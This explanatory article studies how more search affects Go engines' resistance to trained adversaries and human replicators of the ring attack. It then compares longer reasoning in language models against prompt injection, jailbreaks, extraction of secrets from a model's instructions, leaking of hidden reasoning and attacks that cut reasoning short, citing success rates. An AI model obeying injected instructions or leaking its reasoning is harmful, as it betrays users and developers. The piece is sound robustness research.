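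The number of moves between this mistake and its consequence is small and fixed, so the adversary can't lengthen the sequence to put the consequence beyond KataGo's search. The attack therefore works only if KataGo rates the gift highly enough to play it but doesn't search the replies deeply enough to find the result. If there are valuable moves elsewhere, KataGo plays those instead. If there are none, the adversary has no better move than accepting the gift, so KataGo's search is likely to examine that reply.

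The adversary therefore has to balance the value of moves across the whole board, and do so more precisely as KataGo searches more. *Adversarial policies in Go* also describes this need for increasing precision. With a ring, the adversary can instead add moves between KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture and the capture itself.

Atari-adversary does use rings, and it leads v9 to build them with bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across two empty points. A joint is normally a safe connection, because if the opponent plays on one of the empty points, the owner plays on the other. In a sample game on *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, the first joint appears at move 24 and the ring at move 102.

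The adversary surrounds the ring while leaving many of its own stones in atari (open to immediate capture). It then threatens to cut through one of the joints. V9 could save the ring by capturing some of the stones in atari, but it connects the joint instead and fills its own last liberty. The adversary captures the whole ring on the next move.

At that point, the search has to find only one move by the adversary. If v9's network gave the capture a prior of 0.1% (an invented figure), a search that put 500 visits into the connecting move would probably never try the capture. A search that put 4,000 visits there would try it about four times, then more often because the result is so bad for v9. This could explain most of the drop from 81% to 4%, although v9 may have gone wrong earlier in some games.

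Stall-adversary also captures rings, but it begins by passing for several moves. When it plays Black, v9 could win at once by passing too, because White gets compensation points. A KataGo setting that makes the engine pass more cautiously prevents this, and with the setting off, the attack fails when stall-adversary plays Black. Tseng and colleagues expect that an adversary trained with the setting off would have found a different ring attack. They had expected stall-adversary to hold up better against large searches than atari-adversary, because it started from the finished cyclic-adversary, but both weakened in almost the same way as search increased.

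### Shallow traps or costly training

Either the traps are too short to fool a large search, or the researchers lacked the compute to train these adversaries until they found longer ones. For gift-adversary, the length of the trap seems decisive. More training might have helped it balance the board better, but the sequence KataGo has to read would have stayed short.

The best comparison for atari-adversary and stall-adversary, the two adversaries trained against v9, is a9. It beat v9 in 42% of games at 65,536 visits, so v9 still had weaknesses that large searches miss, but the other two adversaries did not find them. All three faced the same limit of 512 visits in training, but they differed in compute and starting point.

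The total compute behind each adversary, including the version it started from, supports the view that training was the limit:

| Adversary | GPU-days in total | Still effective at 65,536 visits? |
|---|---|---|
| Atari-adversary | 1,401 | No |
| Gift-adversary | 1,865 | No |
| Stall-adversary | 2,434 | No |
| Big-adversary | 3,671 | Yes |
| Continuous-adversary | 4,476 | Yes |
| a9 | 7,337 | Yes |

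The split is clean, but six adversaries are too few to establish a compute threshold. The original cyclic-adversary used only 2,223 GPU-days and still won most of its games at ten million visits, though against a network with no training on rings. The version an adversary starts from may matter as much as the compute.

For atari-adversary, moving from 256 to 1,024 visits took slightly more than four times the compute, mainly because each training game used more. To save compute, the researchers usually doubled KataGo's search only after an adversary won 90% of its games at 256 or 512 visits. In the run against the transformer, they stayed at low visits longer because they expected success there to carry over to larger searches. It did, but not for atari-adversary or stall-adversary.

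Compute is only part of the explanation, because both of these adversaries had stopped improving. The atari-adversary started from an early version of the cyclic-adversary that did not yet use rings, and its play kept some similarities with that version. Training may have refined the first attack that worked rather than finding a better one. An adversary that wins only a few percent of its games against a larger search also has few wins to learn from.

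However, a plateau in training does not prove that an adversary has reached its limit. The original cyclic-adversary made little progress against victims that used search for hundreds of GPU-days, then improved abruptly. Tseng and colleagues say they can't predict how much training atari-adversary would need to win even 10% of its games at 65,536 visits, or whether it ever would.

In some earlier rounds of the alternating process, weak adversaries made KataGo seem robust with very little search. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight trained against KataGo using no more than 64 visits, and did badly when it used 16 or more. But a9 later beat the networks from all three rounds, even at 4,096 visits. The researchers consider it equally plausible that those networks were somewhat harder to attack and that the earlier adversaries had got stuck.

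Replaying the lost positions with more visits, as Wang and colleagues did for the 2022 network, would directly measure how deep the traps are. So far, the atari-adversary and stall-adversary results show that v9 can defend against two attacks with a few thousand visits, but not that this much search makes it safe.

### KataGo since May 2024

The May 2024 network was the latest and strongest of its size when Tseng and colleagues chose their victim. The KataGo project had already begun releasing larger, 28-block networks, but the researchers would have had to adapt their modified version of the engine to run them.

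The networks have continued to grow since then. KataGo's training site lists a new 28-block network on 22 March 2026, which it recommends for general use, and a much larger 40-block one on 8 April 2026. Outside contributors trained the 40-block network with additional data, so it may differ from the 2024 networks in more than size. KataGo now uses it to generate self-play games.

KataGo version 1.16.5, dated 25 May 2026, added experimental support for training transformers, but the C++ program that plays the games could not yet run them, according to the release notes (KataGo, 2026).

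As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a newly trained adversary against any of these later networks, at any number of visits. All the win rates above come from networks that KataGo or the researchers had finished by May 2024. The newer networks may be more robust, since they are stronger and the project has had two more years to train on cyclic positions. But each of the three retrained KataGo networks that researchers attacked with a new adversary lost at least 47% of its games at 4,096 visits.

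A new test would not require an especially large amount of compute. Training big-adversary from its starting version took 293 GPU-days, equivalent to about 172 days on an A6000, the graphics card the researchers mostly used. Eight of these cards could do the same training in about three weeks. A test with a 40-block network would take longer because each visit requires more computation, and the attack might also need more training to succeed.

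## Human attackers, and engines the adversary never trained against

The adversaries in the previous sections trained against their victims or closely related engines, and most could run the victim's network while choosing their moves. Someone who meets an engine on a public server can do neither. Search might protect better against such an attacker, who doesn't know which replies the engine favours and so would find it harder to set a trap that the search misses. The researchers have tested this with a human attacker and with the cyclic adversary playing engines other than KataGo.

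### Pelrine's games

Kellin Pelrine, the team's 6-dan amateur, studied the adversary's game records and then played the attack without help from a program. As Wang and colleagues describe it, he starts by placing a small group where the engine will surround it. He then closes in on the resulting ring while securing enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. In PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board game ever*, Pelrine calls the method "not completely trivial" but not "super-difficult" to learn.

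One of his wins was against KataGo at 100,000 visits per move. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, KataGo used a network that David Wu had trained for a tournament and that should be at least as strong as the 2022 one. Pelrine played White:

1. By move 36, he had set up the inside group near the top right.
2. At move 95, he reached a position where Black's best move was to fill the gap in the ring. A deeper search would probably have made KataGo more likely to complete the ring, not less.
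3. By move 122, he had surrounded the ring.
4. By move 210, none of KataGo's stones in the top right could escape, and KataGo resigned.

KataGo had 44 turns between moves 122 and 210. At 100,000 visits per turn, it used up to 4.4 million visits without saving the group.

Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, another open-source engine, at 100,000 visits. At move 95 he passed up a safe connection to try to surround the ring. At move 156 Leela Zero could still have survived by capturing one of the surrounding groups, but it didn't, and it resigned at move 199.

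On the KGS server, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a bot with its own version of KataGo that was then the strongest available there. In the game he lost, he also captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He then won games in which he gave the bot three, five and nine handicap stones, which are extra stones on the board before play starts. With nine stones, a professional would beat any opponent virtually every time. In the nine-stone game, the bot's stones surrounded Pelrine's inside group from the start. When he finished surrounding the ring at move 141, his position still had so many defects that the bot could easily have saved itself. It lost the ring and resigned at move 227.

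Pelrine's wins show that a person can beat KataGo at 100,000 visits without running the engine's network. A reader of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asked whether that KataGo had been weakened, since the adversary had won against ten million visits, but 100,000 visits is nearly 800 times what the 2022 network needs to pass the best humans.

The wins at 100,000 visits don't show how often the attack succeeds, because Wang and colleagues do not report how many attempts those wins took. Against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, Pelrine won six of nine games, so his true win rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 93%. A single win at 100,000 visits is consistent with a rate well below that or just as high. The 14 wins on KGS are better evidence that the method is reliable, but *Human games* gives that bot's rank, 9 dan, and not its visits.

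Pelrine also started with knowledge of the cyclic attack, which the adversary had needed about a million games and constant access to KataGo's network to find. Wang and colleagues see a risk that an attacker could develop an exploit on an open-source system and then use it on a closed one.

### The adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

The researchers also ran the cyclic-adversary, without further training, against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. It used its usual 600 visits and still predicted its opponent's replies with KataGo's network, so many of its predictions were wrong. Both opponents used their final networks and could not resign. To check that they were strong enough, the researchers had them play the 2022 KataGo network at 128 visits, and both won most of those games.

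| Engine | Search per move | Adversary's wins | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | up to 40,000 visits | 8 of 132 | 6.1% | about 3–12% |
| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 rollouts (its term for visits) | 5 of 142 | 3.5% | about 1–8% |

Winning a few per cent of games is remarkable for the adversary, which loses to novices. In the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a member of the team pointed out that someone who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-rated player would have a rating of about 3,245, among the best 250 in the world.

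The ratings that Wang and colleagues collected suggest that an ordinary player of the adversary's rank would have almost no chance of 13 wins in 274 games. GnuGo, an older program, plays at about 10 or 11 kyu on KGS, well above the adversary's 17 kyu, but is rated about 2,100 points below AlphaZero at 800 visits. A player that far behind wins fewer than one game in 100,000. Ratings are unreliable across such large gaps, but even an error of several hundred points would not change the conclusion. The team member also said that the adversary won these games with the cyclic attack, which rules out luck in ordinary play.

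*Transfer*, another page on the site, shows two of the wins against Leela Zero. The adversary won by 354.5 and 367.5 points, exactly the margins for owning all 361 points of the board after adjusting for White's 6.5 points of compensation. The games lasted 625 and 778 moves. Leela Zero could not resign and probably played on long after losing the ring, so the margins are weak evidence of how well the adversary played.

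Both engines still won at least 94% of their games, whereas the adversary almost always beat KataGo at 4,096 visits. The engines' large searches may explain the difference, but so may the differences between the engines and their networks. Other tests suggest that the adversary's unfamiliarity with a network matters more than search. The original adversary rarely beat Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer, even at 512 visits, until it had trained against that network. Their atari-adversary, which they had trained against v9, won 4% of games against the December 2023 KataGo network at 256 visits. Gift-adversary won none against the 2022 network or the transformer, even at 4 visits.

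An adversary can therefore do badly against an unfamiliar engine, even one that hardly searches. But some adversaries do much better, as a9 did against the December 2023 network, so being unfamiliar doesn't reliably protect an engine either.

Wu tested the other engines more directly by running the networks of Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo (another independent copy of AlphaZero) on positions with rings. All three misjudged the rings as badly as KataGo did. He thought some engines might happen to prefer moves that make a ring harder to set up, but that the adversary's win rates were probably low mainly because nobody had trained it against these engines. The team had not put the other engines' networks into the adversary's search because of the programming required, and was not sure that doing so would have helped.

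### Human attacks on later networks

Pelrine later tried to copy three of the newer attacks, this time against the December 2023 KataGo network, which had trained on cyclic positions for a year. He also attacked the vision transformer.

| Attack | Victim | Visits per move | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | KataGo, December 2023 | 1 | won |
| Gift | KataGo, December 2023 | 256 and 512 | several attempts, all lost |
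| Continuous-adversary's ring | KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | won after more than 20 failed attempts |
| Big-adversary's ring | KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | won on the third attempt |
| Ring | Vision transformer | 65,536 | won |

The gift attack is the clearest case of search stopping a person but not a program. Pelrine could not win with it even when KataGo used only 256 visits, half the number at which gift-adversary usually won. *Positional adversarial training*, on the project's website, reports that he had no trouble setting up the position, but KataGo never offered the two stones. The attack depends on a balance between moves that "requires increasing precision at higher visits", and the researchers think gift-adversary can control this balance much more finely than a person can.

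Rings do not need this precision, but copying continuous-adversary was still hard, and carefully reproducing its unusual inside group was not enough. In the game Pelrine won, in May 2024, he arranged for his last threat to also fill a liberty of the ring. That threat, move 277, was to cut off a string of KataGo's stones, and KataGo let him take the string. KataGo could then have saved the ring by capturing part of the inside group, and would still have been well ahead, but it played elsewhere and lost.

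Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo devoted less search to the danger to the ring because the threatening move was also natural for another reason. KataGo made the same critical mistake when they gave it 4,096 visits. Continuous-adversary does not seem to use this trick. It may rely on subtler blind spots that are easier to find with access to the network, or Pelrine may have missed some part of its strategy.

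Big-adversary's attack was much easier for him to copy. He aimed for a large ring and gave his surrounding groups many liberties, so that KataGo would have to detect the danger early. KataGo's last chance came at move 232, 21 moves before he captured the ring at move 253. The traps that beat the 2022 network at ten million visits averaged about eight moves, but that count assumes the fastest possible capture, while his 21 moves include a few delaying threats. Evidently, a person can set a long trap without calculating how far ahead the engine will search.

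The transformer was the easiest engine to exploit, despite having the largest search in the table, but it was also weaker. *Vision transformer*, the site's page on it, reports that it won two of three games against professionals at the same setting. Running 64 search threads weakened its play, and Tseng and colleagues estimate that it was about as strong as a top professional.

More visits therefore do not always make these attacks harder. Pelrine needed over 20 attempts at 512 visits but three at 4,096, where he used a different ring against the same network. He may also have improved with practice, since he played the game at 4,096 visits about six weeks later. Tseng and colleagues think people could beat larger searches too, given many attempts and more planning.

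To measure how much search protects against human attackers, one player would have to use the same attack on one network at several search settings, without knowing which one he faced. Telling a true win rate of 60% from one of 40% would take roughly 95 games per setting, at around 250 moves a game. That is a lot of play for one expert, and nobody appears to have run the experiment.

### What other players have found

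News of Pelrine's wins had reached Go players by 18 February 2023, when a user posted it in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* (2023). Around the same time, the team member in the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* pointed to a video on the Chinese site Bilibili showing ring positions that KataGo and two strong Chinese engines, Golaxy and FineArt, all misjudge. He cautioned that an engine's misjudging a prepared position doesn't prove that an attacker could reach one in a real game. The person who posted the video also appeared to have used the attack to beat several versions of KataGo after giving them nine handicap stones. Another participant wrote that Chinese and Japanese players had used it successfully against FineArt.

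Wang and colleagues reported in 2023 that other people had independently used the attack against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai, an engine that builds on Leela Zero. These reports are good evidence that the weakness is common among engines with convolutional networks and self-play training, and that people other than Pelrine can exploit it. But the paper does not give the number of visits for these games, so it is unclear how much search the engines were using when they lost.

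## Whether more thinking time protects language models

Outside games, the closest parallel to extra search is longer reasoning in a reasoning model, a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. A user or developer can let the model write more steps without retraining it, just as a KataGo user can raise the number of visits. Wang and colleagues draw a similar parallel by grouping tree search with self-reflection and simulation as uses of computation at inference time. Since 2025, several teams have measured whether longer reasoning protects these models from attack. It has helped most where the model can check whether its answer is right, and much less where the rules are vague or the model misreads its input.

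### OpenAI's first measurements

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning models. They varied how much the models reasoned and how much effort the attacker spent. They did not train the models to resist these attacks, so any gain came from the reasoning.

The simplest tasks were arithmetic and harder mathematics problems. Each prompt included a marked passage that the attacker controlled, along with an instruction to ignore it. The attacker succeeded if the model gave a particular wrong answer, such as the correct one plus 1. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate of a ready-made attack fell towards zero as the model did more reasoning. In some cases it rose first, which the researchers attribute to the model needing a minimum amount of reasoning to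 do what the attacker wanted.

They found much the same with prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads, here a web page. More reasoning reduced the attacks' success rate to zero in most settings.

The results for harmful requests were mixed. In one test, another language model had up to 25 attempts to obtain forbidden information on a given topic, and it usually needed only a few, however much the target reasoned. The researchers attribute this more to the test than to the target model. Much of the information also had harmless uses, so the automatic grader could count an answer as a successful attack even though OpenAI's rules allowed it. This makes the result hard to use as evidence for or against reasoning. In another test, which combined 60 clearly forbidden questions with 35 known attacks, the attacks' success rate fell almost steadily as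 the target reasoned more.

The researchers also ran a blind test with human attackers, which nobody appears to have done for Go. Forty testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, in random order and without knowing the level. They collected 20 successful attacks at each level, and the researchers then tried each attack at the other four levels.

| | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
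|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of attacks found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The testers needed about twice as much effort at the highest thinking level as at the lowest, but they still succeeded about once in 23 attempts. Attacks found elsewhere worked about equally well at the top three levels, where the differences of one or two points are too small to be meaningful with only 80 attacks.

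### Open models and newer ones

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment with 12 open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They forced each model to reason for a set length, from 100 to 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Prompt injection succeeded against one model, QwQ-32B, about 65% of the time at 100 tokens and about 25% at 16,000. The success rate for extracting a secret from the same model's instructions fell from about 40% to about 20%. Longer reasoning again brought no clear gain against harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every length.

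These are large gains, but Wu and colleagues used existing sets of attacks and did not adapt them to the longer reasoning. They describe their attacks as straightforward.

More reasoning helped less against altered images. Zaremba and colleagues also tested a version of o1 that accepts images, using 200 pictures that other researchers had altered to make models misidentify them. More reasoning improved its accuracy, but McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that the improvement was small, with the attack's success rate falling from 46% with little reasoning to 39% with the most.

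McDonald and colleagues suspected that reasoning helps only if the model can already make some sense of the altered input. To test this, they gave the same pictures to five models, two of which had been trained on attacked images. Each model answered once directly, in at most 5 tokens, and once after reasoning for up to 500 tokens. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the reasoning added.

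| Model | Trained on attacked images | Gain on ordinary images | Gain on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | no | 12.5 | 6.5 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | lightly | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | extensively | 10.5 | 11 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | no | 5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | no | 10.5 | 5 |

This comparison of the gain under attack with the gain in ordinary use resembles the measure that Tseng and colleagues use for Go. The three models without the special training lost about half of the usual benefit or more, and the other two kept all of it. The evidence is less clear-cut than the researchers' summary of it, because they count a gain only if p is below 0.01. The gains of LLaVA-v1.5 (p = 0.042) and Qwen (p = 0.013) on attacked images would pass the more usual threshold of 0.05.

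The largest effect of thinking in recent figures from a developer goes the wrong way. Anthropic published a system card, a report on a new model's abilities and risks, for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. It includes prompt-injection success rates for three models with the company's additional safeguards switched off:

| Model | With extended thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 17.8% |
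| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 4.30% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 1.01% |

The 31.5% figure comes from tests of the model as a browser agent, which operates websites on a user's behalf, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. With safeguards on, the hijacking rate for Opus 4.8 across 129 test environments was 0.5% with thinking and zero without it.

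Thinking made Opus 4.8 considerably easier to hijack and the two newer models perhaps slightly harder. The test only switched thinking on or off, so we can't tell from it what happens as the thinking budget grows. With thinking on, whatever Anthropic changed between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than eight, a far larger change than thinking made for any of the three models.

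### How a chain of reasoning differs from a tree search

A Go search can, in principle, reach finished games, which the rules score exactly, but a language model's chain of reasoning usually has no endpoint that can be scored this way. The same network writes each step and evaluates it, much as KataGo's search depends on its own network to evaluate positions in the middle of a game.

Some tasks have something close to an exact score. A model can check its answer by redoing a multiplication or rereading an instruction to ignore a marked passage. The success rate of attacks on o1 fell towards zero on these tasks, which resemble the pass exploit, where an exact result was easy to reach. There is no such score for whether a general answer about privacy would help a criminal. Longer reasoning may produce a more careful judgment, but the model has no exact result to check it against.

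The search rule also guarantees that the engine eventually visits every legal move. A language model has no similar guarantee and can keep elaborating one idea without ever considering the alternative. Zaremba and colleagues compared answers given at the same requested level of reasoning and found that, at every level except the lowest, the longest 5% of chains were on average more likely to end in a successful attack than chains of median length. They think the model was stuck in unproductive loops. Harder cases could also explain both the long chains and the failures, without the length itself doing any harm.

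A Go engine always has the same task against an opponent that wants to win. A language model may receive its user's request and an attacker's text in a single input, and it has to work out which parts to obey. Zaremba and colleagues list what a safe response requires:

1. The model can separate the parts of its input, such as instructions and data.
2. A rule exists that settles what it should do.
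3. The model knows the rule.
4. The model can apply the rule to cases unlike those in its training.

In their experiments, extra reasoning helped with the fourth, but they did not examine the first three. In Go, the rules settle those three before play begins.

The attacker also has more influence than in Go over how much computation the defender uses. A KataGo user sets the number of visits, but a reasoning model's effort varies with the prompt even at a fixed setting. Zaremba and colleagues found an attack that made the models reason less. It worked well against o1-mini and less well against o1-preview. A developer could at least detect it by monitoring for unusually short reasoning.

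Finally, the steps along the way can do damage. KataGo can examine a terrible move a thousand times at no cost, because only the move it finally plays counts. If an outsider can read a model's reasoning, anything secret or dangerous in it has already leaked, even when the final answer is harmless. Wu and colleagues express the risk with a simple formula. If each token has at least a probability p of revealing something harmful, the chance that a chain of L tokens reveals it is at least

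1 − (1 − p)^L

If p were, say, 0.01%, the formula would give about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. It assumes that the risk never falls to zero as the model continues, which may not be true once the model has recognised the attack.

Wu and colleagues did find that the risk grows with longer reasoning. When they judged only the reasoning, not the final answer, one model, R1-Qwen-14B, resisted about 90% of prompt injections at 100 tokens but less than 20% at 16,000. Its resistance to extraction fell by roughly 60 percentage points. For harmful requests, the models' refusal rates dropped by 20% to 40%. Wu and colleagues caution that the prompt injection result matters little in practice, because someone who plants an instruction usually cares about what the model finally does.

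Hiding a model's reasoning solves only part of the problem. In a competition that Wu and colleagues describe, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. A model that can use outside tools while it reasons can also take a harmful action before it reaches an answer. In a simulation of this, Phi-4-reason resisted every attack at 100 reasoning tokens but only about 87% at 8,000 tokens. The models in that test had no real access to tools, so the result is a first indication at best.

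### An attacker that trains against longer reasoning

One hypothesis from the Go results is that testing language models against a fixed attack makes extra computation look more protective than it is. In Go, large searches solved most of the traps set by an adversary trained against little search, but none of the five set by an adversary trained against far more search. If language models behave similarly, the falling success rates of ready-made attacks are weak evidence of how well a model would resist an attacker who prepares for long reasoning.

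The human testers in OpenAI's experiment attacked each reasoning level directly, and they still needed twice as many attempts against the highest level as against the lowest. Zaremba and colleagues also used an attack that requires full access to the model's internals, and optimised it on responses produced with different amounts of reasoning. More reasoning helped the model resist this attack in nearly all tasks, but a large enough version remained quite effective at every level they tried. An outside attacker would not normally have this access, so the result is closer to a worst case than to a realistic threat.

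McDonald and colleagues optimised an attack on images from scratch for each amount of computation. They added computation by repeating a protective instruction in the prompt up to five times, which gives the model more text to process but doesn't make it reason for longer. With the largest image alterations they allowed, the attack on LLaVA-v1.5 needed an average of 6.2 optimisation steps without the instruction and 7.4 with five copies. For Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5, the most heavily trained of the three LLaVA models, the average rose from 25.4 to 63.2. Extra computation therefore gave the untrained LLaVA-v1.5 almost no protection against an attacker that adapts.

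*Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest match to the Go experiments with a current model. An automated attacker trained against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra at medium reasoning effort succeeded in 19.4% of single prompt-injection attempts at low effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high. Within ten attempts, it succeeded in 48.4%, 45.0% and 43.6% of cases. More effort protected the model only slightly. On the group of tasks the attacker had trained on, its single attempts succeeded slightly more often at high effort (31.4%) than at medium (29.2%).

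Yin and colleagues did not retrain the attacker at high effort, so they measured how well an existing attack carries over to a larger thinking budget, not what an attacker could achieve by training against that budget. None of these four papers reports running the full procedure used in Go, in which one attacker trains against increasingly large search budgets and is then tested against far larger ones.

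### Errors that the checker shares

The second hypothesis is that extra reasoning can't correct a mistake that the model repeats whenever it checks its own work. KataGo's search has this problem with rings.

The image experiments come closest to testing this. A vision model converts a picture into an internal representation, and all its later reasoning depends on that representation. McDonald and colleagues gave a reasoning model, InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, up to thousands of tokens of reasoning per attacked image. The extra reasoning helped little until they retrained the part that converts the image. One picture showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The original model mentioned the snout four times, concluded that it was absent and gave a wrong answer. The retrained model noted the snout 28 times in 2,048 tokens of reasoning.

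This supports the hypothesis for errors of perception. It is weaker evidence about errors of judgment, where the model reads the text correctly but approves a bad argument each time it rechecks it. Researchers could test those errors as the Go researchers did, by giving a model much larger reasoning budgets on prompts it had failed. Failures that disappear would resemble the short traps, while those that persist at every budget would resemble the five positions that KataGo never solved.

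McDonald and colleagues also conclude that training on attacked inputs makes each unit of extra computation more useful. But in Go, the retrained KataGo networks did not clearly gain more from each doubling of visits against newly trained adversaries than the 2022 network had. The attacked pictures in the table above were made in advance, and KataGo also did very well with a little search against the adversary it had retrained on.
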